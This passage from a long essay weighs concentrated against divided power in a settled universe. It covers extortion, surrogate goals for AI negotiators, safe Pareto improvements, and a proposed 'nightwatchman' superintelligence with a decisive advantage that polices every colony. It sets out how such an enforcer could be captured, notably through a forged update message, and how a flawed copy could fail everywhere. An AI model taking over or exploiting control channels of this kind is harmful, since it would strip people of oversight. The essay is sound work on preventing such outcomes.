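| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | 1.45% | 2.45% |
| 20% | 1% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 1% | 5.5% | 15.5% |

*Expected malign share when malign owners start with 1 percent of resources.*

If the winner is no more likely to be malign than a random owner, a collapse doesn't change the share of power that malign owners hold on average, just as a lottery gives the same average result as an equal split. The danger is that a struggle may favor malign owners.

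The risk of collapse alone does not make concentration safer. Suppose someone who took over at the start and the winner of a later struggle would each have a 10 percent chance of being malign. The expected malign share would be 10 percent under concentration but 2.8 percent under division, because division might not collapse. Herd's argument therefore works best if a later struggle would produce a worse ruler than an early takeover. If the early ruler had a 2 percent chance of being malign, the later winner's chance would have to be above 6 percent for division to have the higher expected malign share. That is plausible if the early ruler came to power peacefully and the later one had to destroy a series of armed rivals, but less plausible if both seized power by force.

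Even a small risk of collapse adds up if it never goes away. At 0.1 percent per century, the chance of a collapse within a thousand centuries is 63 percent. A ban on torment would not help after a collapse, since nobody could make the winner obey it. In the 2.8 percent example, a ban that stopped 99 percent of the harm under continued division would reduce that harm from 0.8 points to 0.008, but the 2 points from collapse would remain.

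### Harm that crosses every border

Some owners might be able to ruin everything without conquering anyone. The standard example is vacuum decay. If it is possible, starting it might take the energy of a star. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Other candidates include swarms of self-copying warships, highly contagious ideas that wreck any civilization that hears them, and faster-than-light travel, which would let an attacker arrive without warning.

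All of these are highly speculative. Nobody knows whether vacuum decay can be triggered, known physics gives little reason to expect faster-than-light travel, and defenders could probably stop the warships if they found them before they multiplied. As the destroyer model showed, even a rare person with such a weapon could spoil a divided future. But a selfish owner would gain more by threatening to destroy the universe than by doing it, since he could demand a large part of everyone else's stars.

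### Why the people making threats need not be malign

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example of a threat. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice also has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Paying would leave Bob with $9,000, and the button would leave him with nothing, so he does better to pay if he thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that Alice means it. But once he has refused, Alice would only lose money by pressing the button. To be believed, she has to commit in advance, perhaps by giving the button to an AI that will press it automatically if he refuses. This is worth doing if she thinks Bob is more than one-third likely to pay. If he is equally likely to pay or refuse, she gains $250 on average and he loses $5,500, mostly from the cases where he refuses.

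If Alice could predict Bob's answer perfectly, she would never have to press the button, because she would threaten him only when he was going to give in. Threats are carried out mostly because the person making them misjudged the other side.

In the version from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he hands over resources. Alice is selfish rather than malign, and she chooses cruelty because Bob will give up resources to prevent it. If he cared more about old paintings, she would threaten to burn those. So t, the share of resources that goes into executed threats, could be substantial even if there were no sadists. People with a high exchange rate k are especially attractive targets, because they would give up the most to prevent suffering.

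Suppose owners willing to make threats hold a tenth of all resources and set aside 5 percent of their share for carrying out threats. Suppose also that they use a fifth of what they set aside, because some targets refuse. Then t is 0.1 percent, enough to cancel a third of the good in the earlier example with k = 100.

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that even small amounts of executed threats matter if bads weigh more than goods, or if some bads take far fewer resources to produce than goods. If threats used a large share of resources, most of the value could be lost even on views that weigh goods and bads equally. They say they have not looked into threats deeply. Little public research exists, partly because people worry that writing about threats will encourage them.

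Extortion can also do harm even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought points out that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are willing. Suppose benign owners hold 30 percent of the stars and malign owners hold 1 percent. If the malign owners extorted a tenth of the benign owners' stars, their share would rise from 1 to 4 percent. A single ruler with no rivals would face none of these threats, which is an advantage of concentrating power.

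A sadist would be especially good at extortion. Alice has to convince Bob that she would press a button that costs her money, but everyone would believe a sadist would press it, since he would enjoy the result. But his victims would have less reason to believe he would leave them alone after they paid.

### Refusing to pay

One response to extortion is to never give in. If Alice knew that Bob would refuse nine times out of ten, she would expect to lose $350 by threatening him, so she wouldn't threaten him. *[Stub] Extortion and Pascal’s wager* applies this policy to religion. It suggests responding to a god who offers heaven but ignoring one who threatens hell, assuming we can tell trade from extortion.

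The policy protects Bob only if Alice believes he will follow it. If she still thinks he is as likely to pay as not, she will commit to the threat, and his new firmness will raise the chance that she presses the button from 50 to 90 percent. Two sides can also commit at the same time. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. The successors' demands are then incompatible, and neither can back down.

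Baumann raises another problem in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. A policy of refusal makes threats less profitable, so threateners might punish people who have it in order to discourage others from adopting it. They would aim the punishment at whatever those people care about most. Baumann still thinks refusing may prove valuable, but he would first like to make threats less dangerous.

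### Giving threateners a harmless target

Baumann proposes adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives extortionists something harmless to threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in 2016, and Baumann published the first post about it in 2017.

In Baumann's example, a woman who fears death threats makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a harmless ball of metal. People can't easily change what they care about, but they could give such a surrogate goal to an AI that negotiates for them.

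*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as he would about her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success.

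In the earlier example, suppose Alice's $500 button destroyed a worthless token that Bob's agent valued as highly as his $10,000. Alice would still gain $250 on average, but Bob's average loss would fall from $5,500 to $500. The $500 loss would remain because surrogate goals don't stop extortionists from collecting payments. Surrogate goals reduce t, but malign owners could still increase their share.

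For this to work, Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the token. She also needs a reason to prefer the harmless threat, and she has none if the agent responds to harmful and harmless threats in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent a little less likely to give in to harmful threats. The drawback is that someone who failed to notice the surrogate goal would still make a harmful threat, and the agent would be more likely to refuse it.

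Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that the two sides often won't fully know how attractive each kind of threat is. The problem is harder when many people are involved. If a woman and her relatives all adopt different surrogate goals, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make the platinum sphere she has adopted the goal of preventing puts pressure only on her. An extortionist might therefore prefer the death threat.

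Surrogate goals are also much less likely to deflect a sadist. Alice doesn't mind whether she burns her money or spends it on advertisements, because she only wants Bob to leave the market. A sadist would rather have a real victim if his target refuses. Even if surrogate goals worked perfectly against greedy owners, malign ones would still have a reason to make harmful threats.

### Replacing a war with an argument

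A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how people bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) explain the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them.

If one country sends an army to claim the desert and the other holds back, the first gets 2 points and the second gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war and each gets −3. Each country leaves the decision to a commission of experts, and nobody can predict what the commissions will do.

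Before the commissions decide, the countries could agree to change their instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, but each may send its country's leader to claim the desert. If both leaders turn up, the commissions must treat this as being as bad as a war. The commissions now have the same choices with the same scores as before, so they should decide the same way. When both countries would have sent armies, they now send their leaders to argue in the desert, and each country actually gets 1 point instead of −3. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise an army could defeat the unarmed side.

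The countries only have to assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that the commissions treat games with the same structure the same way. The countries don't need to agree on who deserves the oil or guess how likely a war would have been.

The same idea can apply when bargaining has already failed. In another example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two parties negotiate over the values of a future AI. One demands half of the influence, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could agree in advance that if their demands clash, each will try to take over without using the device. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this renegotiation. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises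 that the other side can check afterward, including disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions.

More such agreements become possible if money can change hands. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider players who can pay each other or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on how the bargaining turns out. They prove that, with an outsider, a safe Pareto improvement exists in essentially every game except constant-sum games, where whatever one side gains, the other loses.

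That exception matters for malice. If a sadist wants only victims, and his neighbor wants only for there to be none, nothing can make them both better off. They can still make a deal if each also wants other things, such as territory or safety from attack.

People may not use a safe Pareto improvement even when one is available. If Aliceland's commission knew a clash would only lead to an argument, it might claim the desert every time, much as insured people sometimes take more risks. Bobbesia might foresee this and refuse to sign. The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries that the parties might insist on different agreements, or make hasty commitments that rule all of them out. It expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it is not confident enough to leave the matter to them. The proofs show that threats and wars could become much less harmful, but they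 don't establish how much smaller t would be among billions of owners.

### Paying malign owners to stop

Benign owners could buy off malign ones instead of resisting them. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which both sides feel that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. A deal with a sadist would be more one-sided, because only the buyer would have a moral motive. Forethought gives the example of buying a caged bird to set it free.

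Suppose a sadist values a galaxy of victims at 1 and a galaxy of private luxuries at 0.6. To give up the victims, he would need another two-thirds of a galaxy, because one and two-thirds galaxies of luxuries are also worth 1 to him. If sadists hold 1 percent of the stars, buying them all off would take about 0.7 percent of the stars, which benign owners with 30 percent could easily spare. At k = 100, the deal would raise the value of the future from −0.7 to about 0.29.

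The deal depends on the sadist wanting something else almost as much as he wants victims. If he valued a galaxy of luxuries at only a hundredth of a galaxy of victims, he would demand 99 more galaxies for each one he converted from torment to luxuries. A fanatic who believes that God requires the punishment of sinners might refuse any offer. The buyers also have to be sure that he won't use the extra galaxies for torment. Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, which would solve that problem.

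A harder problem is that the payments reward malice. People who buy caged birds to free them give trappers a reason to catch more. *Counterfactual Trust* describes a homeowner whose neighbor proposes an extension that would block an ocean view. If the neighbor really wants the extension but the homeowner values the view more, a payment makes both better off. But the neighbor may have proposed the extension only to get the payment, and the homeowner can't easily tell. The post suggests that this is why people prohibit such deals as extortion.

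In the galaxy example, indifferent owners hold 69 percent of the stars. If they all pretended to be sadists and demanded the same price, the payments would total about 47 percent of the stars, more than benign owners have. Changing the offer would not expose the pretenders, because any offer good enough for a real sadist is even better for someone who has no wish to torment anyone. The people who care most about suffering would be the easiest to cheat. Someone with k = 100 and enough stars to pay every claimant would rather do so than pay none, as long as at least one in 150 was a real sadist.

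AI systems that could reliably read people's motives would expose owners who only pretended to be malign, but some owners might then become truly malign to qualify for payment. A greedy owner could alter his own mind, or hand his galaxy to an AI that really wanted victims. Buyers could avoid this by paying only for malice that clearly existed before anyone expected to be paid for it, such as a long-standing feud or a doctrine a sect had preached for centuries.

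## Dividing power while forbidding the worst uses

If a ban prevented everyone from creating victims, benign owners would not have to give up galaxies to buy off malign ones, and nobody would have a reason to pretend to be a sadist. The ban would also stop greedy owners from carrying out threats to torture someone.

An enforced floor bans every power holder from the worst uses of resources while leaving power divided. The most detailed proposal is Forethought's "nightwatchman", named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does nothing but protect people, property and contracts.

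### Why punishment would come too late

On Earth, the police usually act after a crime, and the threat of punishment deters others. This would hardly work between galaxies. If an owner conquered an inhabited galaxy, the neighbors might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Each would also prefer to strengthen its own defenses and leave the fighting to someone else. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, as they did by ship between England and Australia in the 19th century. Nobody knows how quickly control weakens with longer delays.

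If defense has the advantage, a rescue might fail. So the enforcer has to be in place before the crime, with enough power to prevent it.

The proposal develops a passing suggestion in the space governance supplement to Plan A. Every probe sent to settle another star system would carry a superintelligent AI, called the nightwatchman. A slow probe, or one that could not copy itself, could safely go without a nightwatchman. But the first probe able to win a race for space would need one, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up, or might find a colony strong enough to defeat it.

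After arrival, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage, so nobody in the colony could overpower it. It might have to monitor industrial growth and check that any new superintelligence was either loyal to it or unable to interfere. It would block probes that didn't carry a copy of itself, so the system would spread with the settlers. It would also audit how people used computing power and other resources, and stop anyone who tried to seize another owner's property, destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. The inhabitants would otherwise govern themselves.

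The nightwatchman could also help owners trade. Suppose Earl, on Earth, promises to fill some of his computers with blissful minds if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. From a distance, Earl can't tell which kind of mind Andy's computers are running, and he might keep his promise for two million years before learning that Andy had cheated. If both agreed to let their nightwatchmen enforce the contract, neither could cheat. More such trade would raise the share of resources that serves the good. Forethought also raises the possibility that the nightwatchman could collect taxes for public goods.

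The rules could change after launch. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, or a scientist discovered a new way to destroy the universe, a message would go out to every nightwatchman. But as the universe expands, messages from the center will eventually stop reaching the most distant settlements, and their rules will then be final.

### The rules in Plan A

The supplement suggested a nightwatchman to protect property, but Plan A also includes universal rights that limit what owners may do. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious and secular fanatics. A defender of the plan responded by summing up these rights as "no slavery, no torture" rules and suggested that they might include a right to leave. The reader replied that such laws were poorly defined and nowhere near sufficient.

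A right to leave protects only people who can want to leave. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, asks what would stop believers from telling their AI systems to keep them faithful forever. Once a few had done it, others might copy them to prove their devotion. The defender expects few believers to go that far and suggests a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up.

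The defender also argues that religious wars used to be common, and that agreeing to leave each other alone has worked better than most other deals. A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* disputes this, citing the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, which was terrible for the country's women.

People who mainly want to prevent extreme suffering have less to disagree about, because they don't have to settle how much dogma to tolerate. A colony whose members could never doubt their religion would be sad, but it might contain no torment. The ban on the worst uses of power must stop colonies whose doctrine requires a hell.

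### What counts as prohibited suffering

The ban has to define what it prohibits, and a definition can leave out a lot. The United Nations Convention against Torture of 1984 covers severe pain that someone inflicts on purpose, but only if a public official takes part or allows it, so a private sadist on his own planet could escape the ban. The convention also excludes pain that results from lawful punishment, which could exempt a sect whose criminal law prescribed hell as a punishment.

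Plan A's supplement accepts that a superintelligence might have to think hard about where the boundaries lie. According to the discussion of *AI 2040*, the supplement asks what negative experiences are, and whether a bad one might be acceptable if it were necessary for a very good life. Most people would want an exception for grief or for training for a marathon, but a cruel owner could use the same exception to justify his prisoners' agony by claiming that it was preparing them for a wonderful afterlife.

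Digital minds make the problem harder. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that simply applying current human norms to them would not always be appropriate, because their natures may differ so much from ours. A digital mind might suffer without screaming or trying to escape. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would experience a year in under nine hours, so a limit on how long anyone may be in pain would have to specify whether it meant subjective time or clock time.

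Some of this suffering might occur only inside a simulation. An AI trying to predict how a frightened person would behave might simulate that person in such detail that the simulation was frightened too. Writers on AI call this "mindcrime". A reader of the supplement thought its exception for necessary experiences could be read broadly enough to permit mindcrime to improve predictions.

One reply is that a ban doesn't need an exact boundary to prevent most of the abuses it targets. Whatever we conclude about insects or simple programs, simulating a human being in constant agony would clearly violate it. The authorities could also prohibit anything with a serious chance of involving extreme suffering, though this would block some harmless projects. The weakness of this reply is that sadists would look for the worst things still allowed.

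The other reply is to let a superintelligence work out the definition. But a reader of *AI 2040* asked why an AI that could do this wouldn't soon solve most of moral philosophy, so that people could wait for its answers before negotiating any treaty about space. One of the scenario's authors largely agreed, and said the scenario described particular rules to make the story concrete. The author also conceded that making AI this good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. If it doesn't happen, people will have to write the definition with roughly the understanding of suffering they have now.

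### One flaw in every copy

If all the nightwatchmen were identical, they would share any flaw, and a flaw could be disastrous because they could overpower every colony. Using different designs would avoid a shared flaw, but the more designs there are, the more likely it is that at least one is flawed. Forethought sees no way to escape this trade-off completely.

Which side of the trade-off matters more depends on what the nightwatchman is supposed to prevent. Suppose each design has an independent 1 percent chance of failing. Using a single design then carries a 1 percent chance of leaving every colony unprotected. If ten designs each guard a tenth of the colonies, there is a 9.6 percent chance that at least one fails. One design is much safer if a single unprotected colony could destroy the universe. For suffering confined to one star system, the average share of colonies left unprotected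 is 1 percent either way.

The required reliability differs just as much. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across the whole future and all civilizations, to be well below one. With billions of galaxies, each containing millions of settled systems, a nightwatchman would have to fail less than once in a million billion cases. That standard makes sense for vacuum decay. Damon Binder thinks there is about a 25 percent chance that someone could trigger it on purpose. No one can achieve such reliability today, though Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software may eventually provide it.

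A ban on torment would be worth having even if it were far less reliable. If sadists controlled 1 percent of a million billion colonized star systems, and one nightwatchman in a million failed, about ten million systems would still be available for torture. That number is horrifying, but it is a millionth of what it would be without a ban.

It would also help to put two independently designed nightwatchmen on every probe and let either one stop a prohibited act. If each had a 1 percent chance of failing, both would fail once in 10,000 cases. But they might disagree about what the rules meant, and either could then block something good.

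### Surveillance and freedom

A nightwatchman would have to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch probes or disable the nightwatchman itself. Forethought thinks this could mean monitoring every large industrial facility in every star system, and accepts that some people would find the future less valuable as a result. It says we shouldn't trust any present government with such power, because tools for catching terrorists can also be used to find dissidents.

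Forethought replies that enforcement should be narrow. It would not be a catastrophe if a few people avoided a galactic tax, so the nightwatchman could be lax about taxes and extremely strict about vacuum decay. Forethought also points to work on "structured transparency", which aims to reveal only the information a particular check needs. For example, an automated inspector could examine a computer and report only whether it contained a tortured mind.

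The ban on suffering would probably be the hardest to enforce this way. Forethought hopes that only large-scale industry will need watching. That may be enough to catch someone building a fleet, but torture doesn't require much industry. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, and a human brain uses about 20. If digital minds needed as much power as brains, a hidden facility using a billionth of the Sun's output could run about 20 quadrillion of them, more than two million times the number of people now alive. Finding such a facility would mean inspecting fairly small computers, including ones that hold people's private thoughts.

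How much this gap matters depends on the attitudes to risk discussed earlier. Someone who wants to minimize expected suffering would be glad to confine sadists to a billionth of their resources, but this would gain very little for someone who wants to avoid any astronomical suffering at all.

Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to others, and because most lives might come after that point, only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance. But Forethought admits that this would leave suffering risks unprevented. If most lives did come after the shutdown, most possible victims would be unprotected.

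Suppose a ban stops 99 percent of the harm that malign owners intend, but 99 percent of lives come after it ends. Malign owners would then do about 99 percent of the harm they intended over the whole future. In the earlier example with k = 100, where the ruler is more likely than the many owners to do good, an effective ban made division preferable unless the ruler's chance of being malign was below 0.21 percent. If the ban ends, that threshold rises to 1.19 percent, almost the same as with no ban. People who want the floor in order to prevent suffering should therefore insist that at least this part of it be permanent, which makes the next objection more serious.

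### Rules fixed too early, or by the wrong people

A legal code fixed for all time in 1700 would probably have permitted slavery, and Forethought is glad that no past government could make its laws permanent. It warns that a permanent code may prevent moral progress if it forbids too much and is too hard to change, but that people will get around it or rewrite it if it forbids too little or is too easy to change.

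Forethought would delay the final version until people had reflected carefully, and perhaps delay settlement too. It argues that its proposal locks in less than the alternatives it considers, such as filling the universe with blissful matter or letting a wise AI make every important decision. Settlers could also expand in stages, starting with a small part of the solar system, to learn how people break the rules before distances become too great to correct mistakes.

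*How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* recommends that major new global institutions be explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless their members reauthorize them. It cites Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later and took four years. Other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were not final.

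Expiry dates on bans would work well while everyone lives near the Sun, but less well across galaxies. A vote from a colony two million light-years away would take at least two million years to arrive. If the colony's ban lapsed without a renewal, a sadist there could wait for it to expire, but a ban that continued by default would be permanent in practice. Temporary rules therefore make the most sense before the first fast probes leave.

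Forethought leaves open who should vote. If people can copy themselves, a fanatic could create a trillion voters who agree with him. Even an honest vote might allow torment for people who supposedly deserve it. People who want a hell to exist, like some of those in the survey about endless punishment, would probably be a minority, but other voters might agree to this exception in return for support on another issue. One safeguard would be to let voters add protections against torment but never remove them, though they could then never correct a mistaken protection.

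### Whether the enforcer is itself a singleton

The nightwatchmen would easily meet one part of Bostrom's definition of a singleton, since nobody in any colony could threaten their supremacy. They would also enforce the boundaries between owners, decide which probes may leave, and possibly collect taxes. These powers are close to the control over territory and taxation that Bostrom had in mind.

Billions of machines that cannot communicate with each other may not be the single agency that the definition requires. They could not jointly decide anything new. But they would all apply the same code, and Bostrom counted a moral code that enforced itself everywhere as a possible singleton. The nightwatchmen form a singleton that makes very few decisions, as long as every copy keeps following the code. If their designs or rules diverge, each region has its own supreme power.

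So the choice between one ruler and many owners is partly a choice between two singletons, the ruler and the nightwatchman. With a nightwatchman, it matters less who owns the stars and much more who writes the code, builds the machines and can update them.

Plan A has a similar arrangement for Earth. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes handing the "sovereignty layer" of government to AI systems once people are very certain the systems are aligned, while human leaders keep making policy. If someone attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear weapons, the AI in control of the missiles would refuse. These systems could presumably take over the government, so the limit on their power comes from their design.

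The same is true of the nightwatchman. It would have as much force as a sole ruler, but if its design worked, it would use that force only to stop people. With a badly written code, it could then forbid harmless things or fail to protect victims, but it could not create suffering across galaxies. It could, however, make rescue impossible if the code protected property and failed to name some kind of suffering, because it would then defend the owner against anyone who came to free the victims.

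If the design failed, the nightwatchman might be as dangerous as a malign ruler. A bug that disabled the ban everywhere would leave sadists with the 1 percent of resources they already had, but a bug that let one sadist command every nightwatchman would give that person all the resources. The most obvious route to such a takeover is the update channel, because a forged message could spread to every colony that still accepted new rules.

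Forethought treats this as decisive. If nobody could provide strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, its authors would probably oppose the whole scheme. Let u be the chance that a malign actor gains control of it. Then:

Expected malign harm = u + (1 − u)·e·m

Suppose malign owners hold 1 percent of resources and a nightwatchman enforcing the ban would stop 99 percent of the harm they would do. Without the nightwatchman, the expected harm is 1 percent of the harm in a wholly malign future. With it, the expected harm is lower only if u, the chance that someone malign captures the nightwatchman, is below about 0.99 percent. If the chance of capture were 10 percent and the chance that the captor was malign were also 10 percent, u would be 1 percent and the nightwatchman would be slightly worse than nothing. If the chance of capture were 1 percent instead,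 the expected harm would fall to about 0.11 percent.

The rarer malice is, the stronger the guarantee has to be. If malign owners held only 0.05 percent of resources, the lowest of the earlier estimates, u would have to be below about 0.05 percent. If they held 3 percent, the highest estimate, u could be almost 3 percent.

This calculation leaves out one advantage of a nightwatchman. Without an enforcer, divided power might collapse into rule by one winner. In the earlier example, a 20 percent chance of collapse raised the expected malign share to 2.8 percent. A nightwatchman that prevented owners from conquering each other would be an improvement as long as u was below about 2.8 percent.

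Whether u would be lower than s, the chance that a sole ruler is malign, depends mostly on the builders. Thousands of experts from rival countries could inspect the nightwatchman's design for years before the first launch, which nobody can do with a usurper's character. But some authority must first be able to prevent any launch without a nightwatchman. If that authority were a single government or company, it would already have nearly total power, and its leaders might decide they no longer needed a floor. An agreement among rivals who checked each other's work would be safer, though slower and more likely to break down.

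A ban on the worst uses could in principle bind a single owner too. If it stopped 99 percent of what a malign owner intended, his owning everything would be far less dangerous. But someone who had just seized the universe would have little reason to accept an enforcer that could overpower him.

### How much an imperfect floor would help

Malign owners could get around the ban by hiding prohibited acts or by switching to forms of suffering that the code doesn't name. Let v be the fraction of prohibited harm that they manage to hide. Let x be how much suffering they can still cause by legal means, as a fraction of what they would cause without a ban. If owners who can't hide their crimes switch to legal cruelty, then:

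e = v + (1 − v)·x

| Prohibited harm that owners hide | No legal forms of cruelty | Legal forms a tenth as bad | Legal forms half as bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 10.9% | 50.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 28% | 60% |

*Share of their intended harm that malign owners still cause.*

If nightwatchmen catch 99 percent of prohibited harm, but the cruelty that remains legal is a tenth as bad as what is banned, malign owners still do 10.9 percent of the harm they intended. Perfect detection would reduce this to 10 percent, while a ban that covered all cruelty would reduce it to 1 percent. Once enforcement is fairly good, the wording of the ban matters more than additional surveillance.

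Even an imperfect ban on the worst uses of power changes the comparison with a single ruler. In the same example with k = 100, a single ruler is preferable without a ban if his chance of being malign is below 1.2 percent. With a well-enforced ban, that limit falls to about 0.31 percent if legal cruelty is a tenth as bad as the banned kind, and to about 0.71 percent if it is half as bad.

The most important gap in a ban may be suffering caused without malice. In that example, indifferent owners hold 69 percent of the stars. If they cause 1 percent as much suffering as sadists would with the same resources, through farms or careless simulations, their total is 0.69 percent of what a wholly malign future would contain. Sadists would add only 0.01 percent if a ban stopped 99 percent of their harm. A code that prohibited only deliberate torture would therefore miss nearly all the remaining suffering.

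If the code also stopped 99 percent of the suffering caused by carelessness, dividing power would be worth about 0.28. A single ruler not bound by any such code would be worth 0 even if he were certainly not malign, because the suffering he might cause through indifference would cancel the good he might do. But a ban on causing suffering carelessly would be much harder to pass than a ban on torture. Hardly anyone would admit to wanting the right to torture, but billions of people already pay for factory farming and might vote to protect it.
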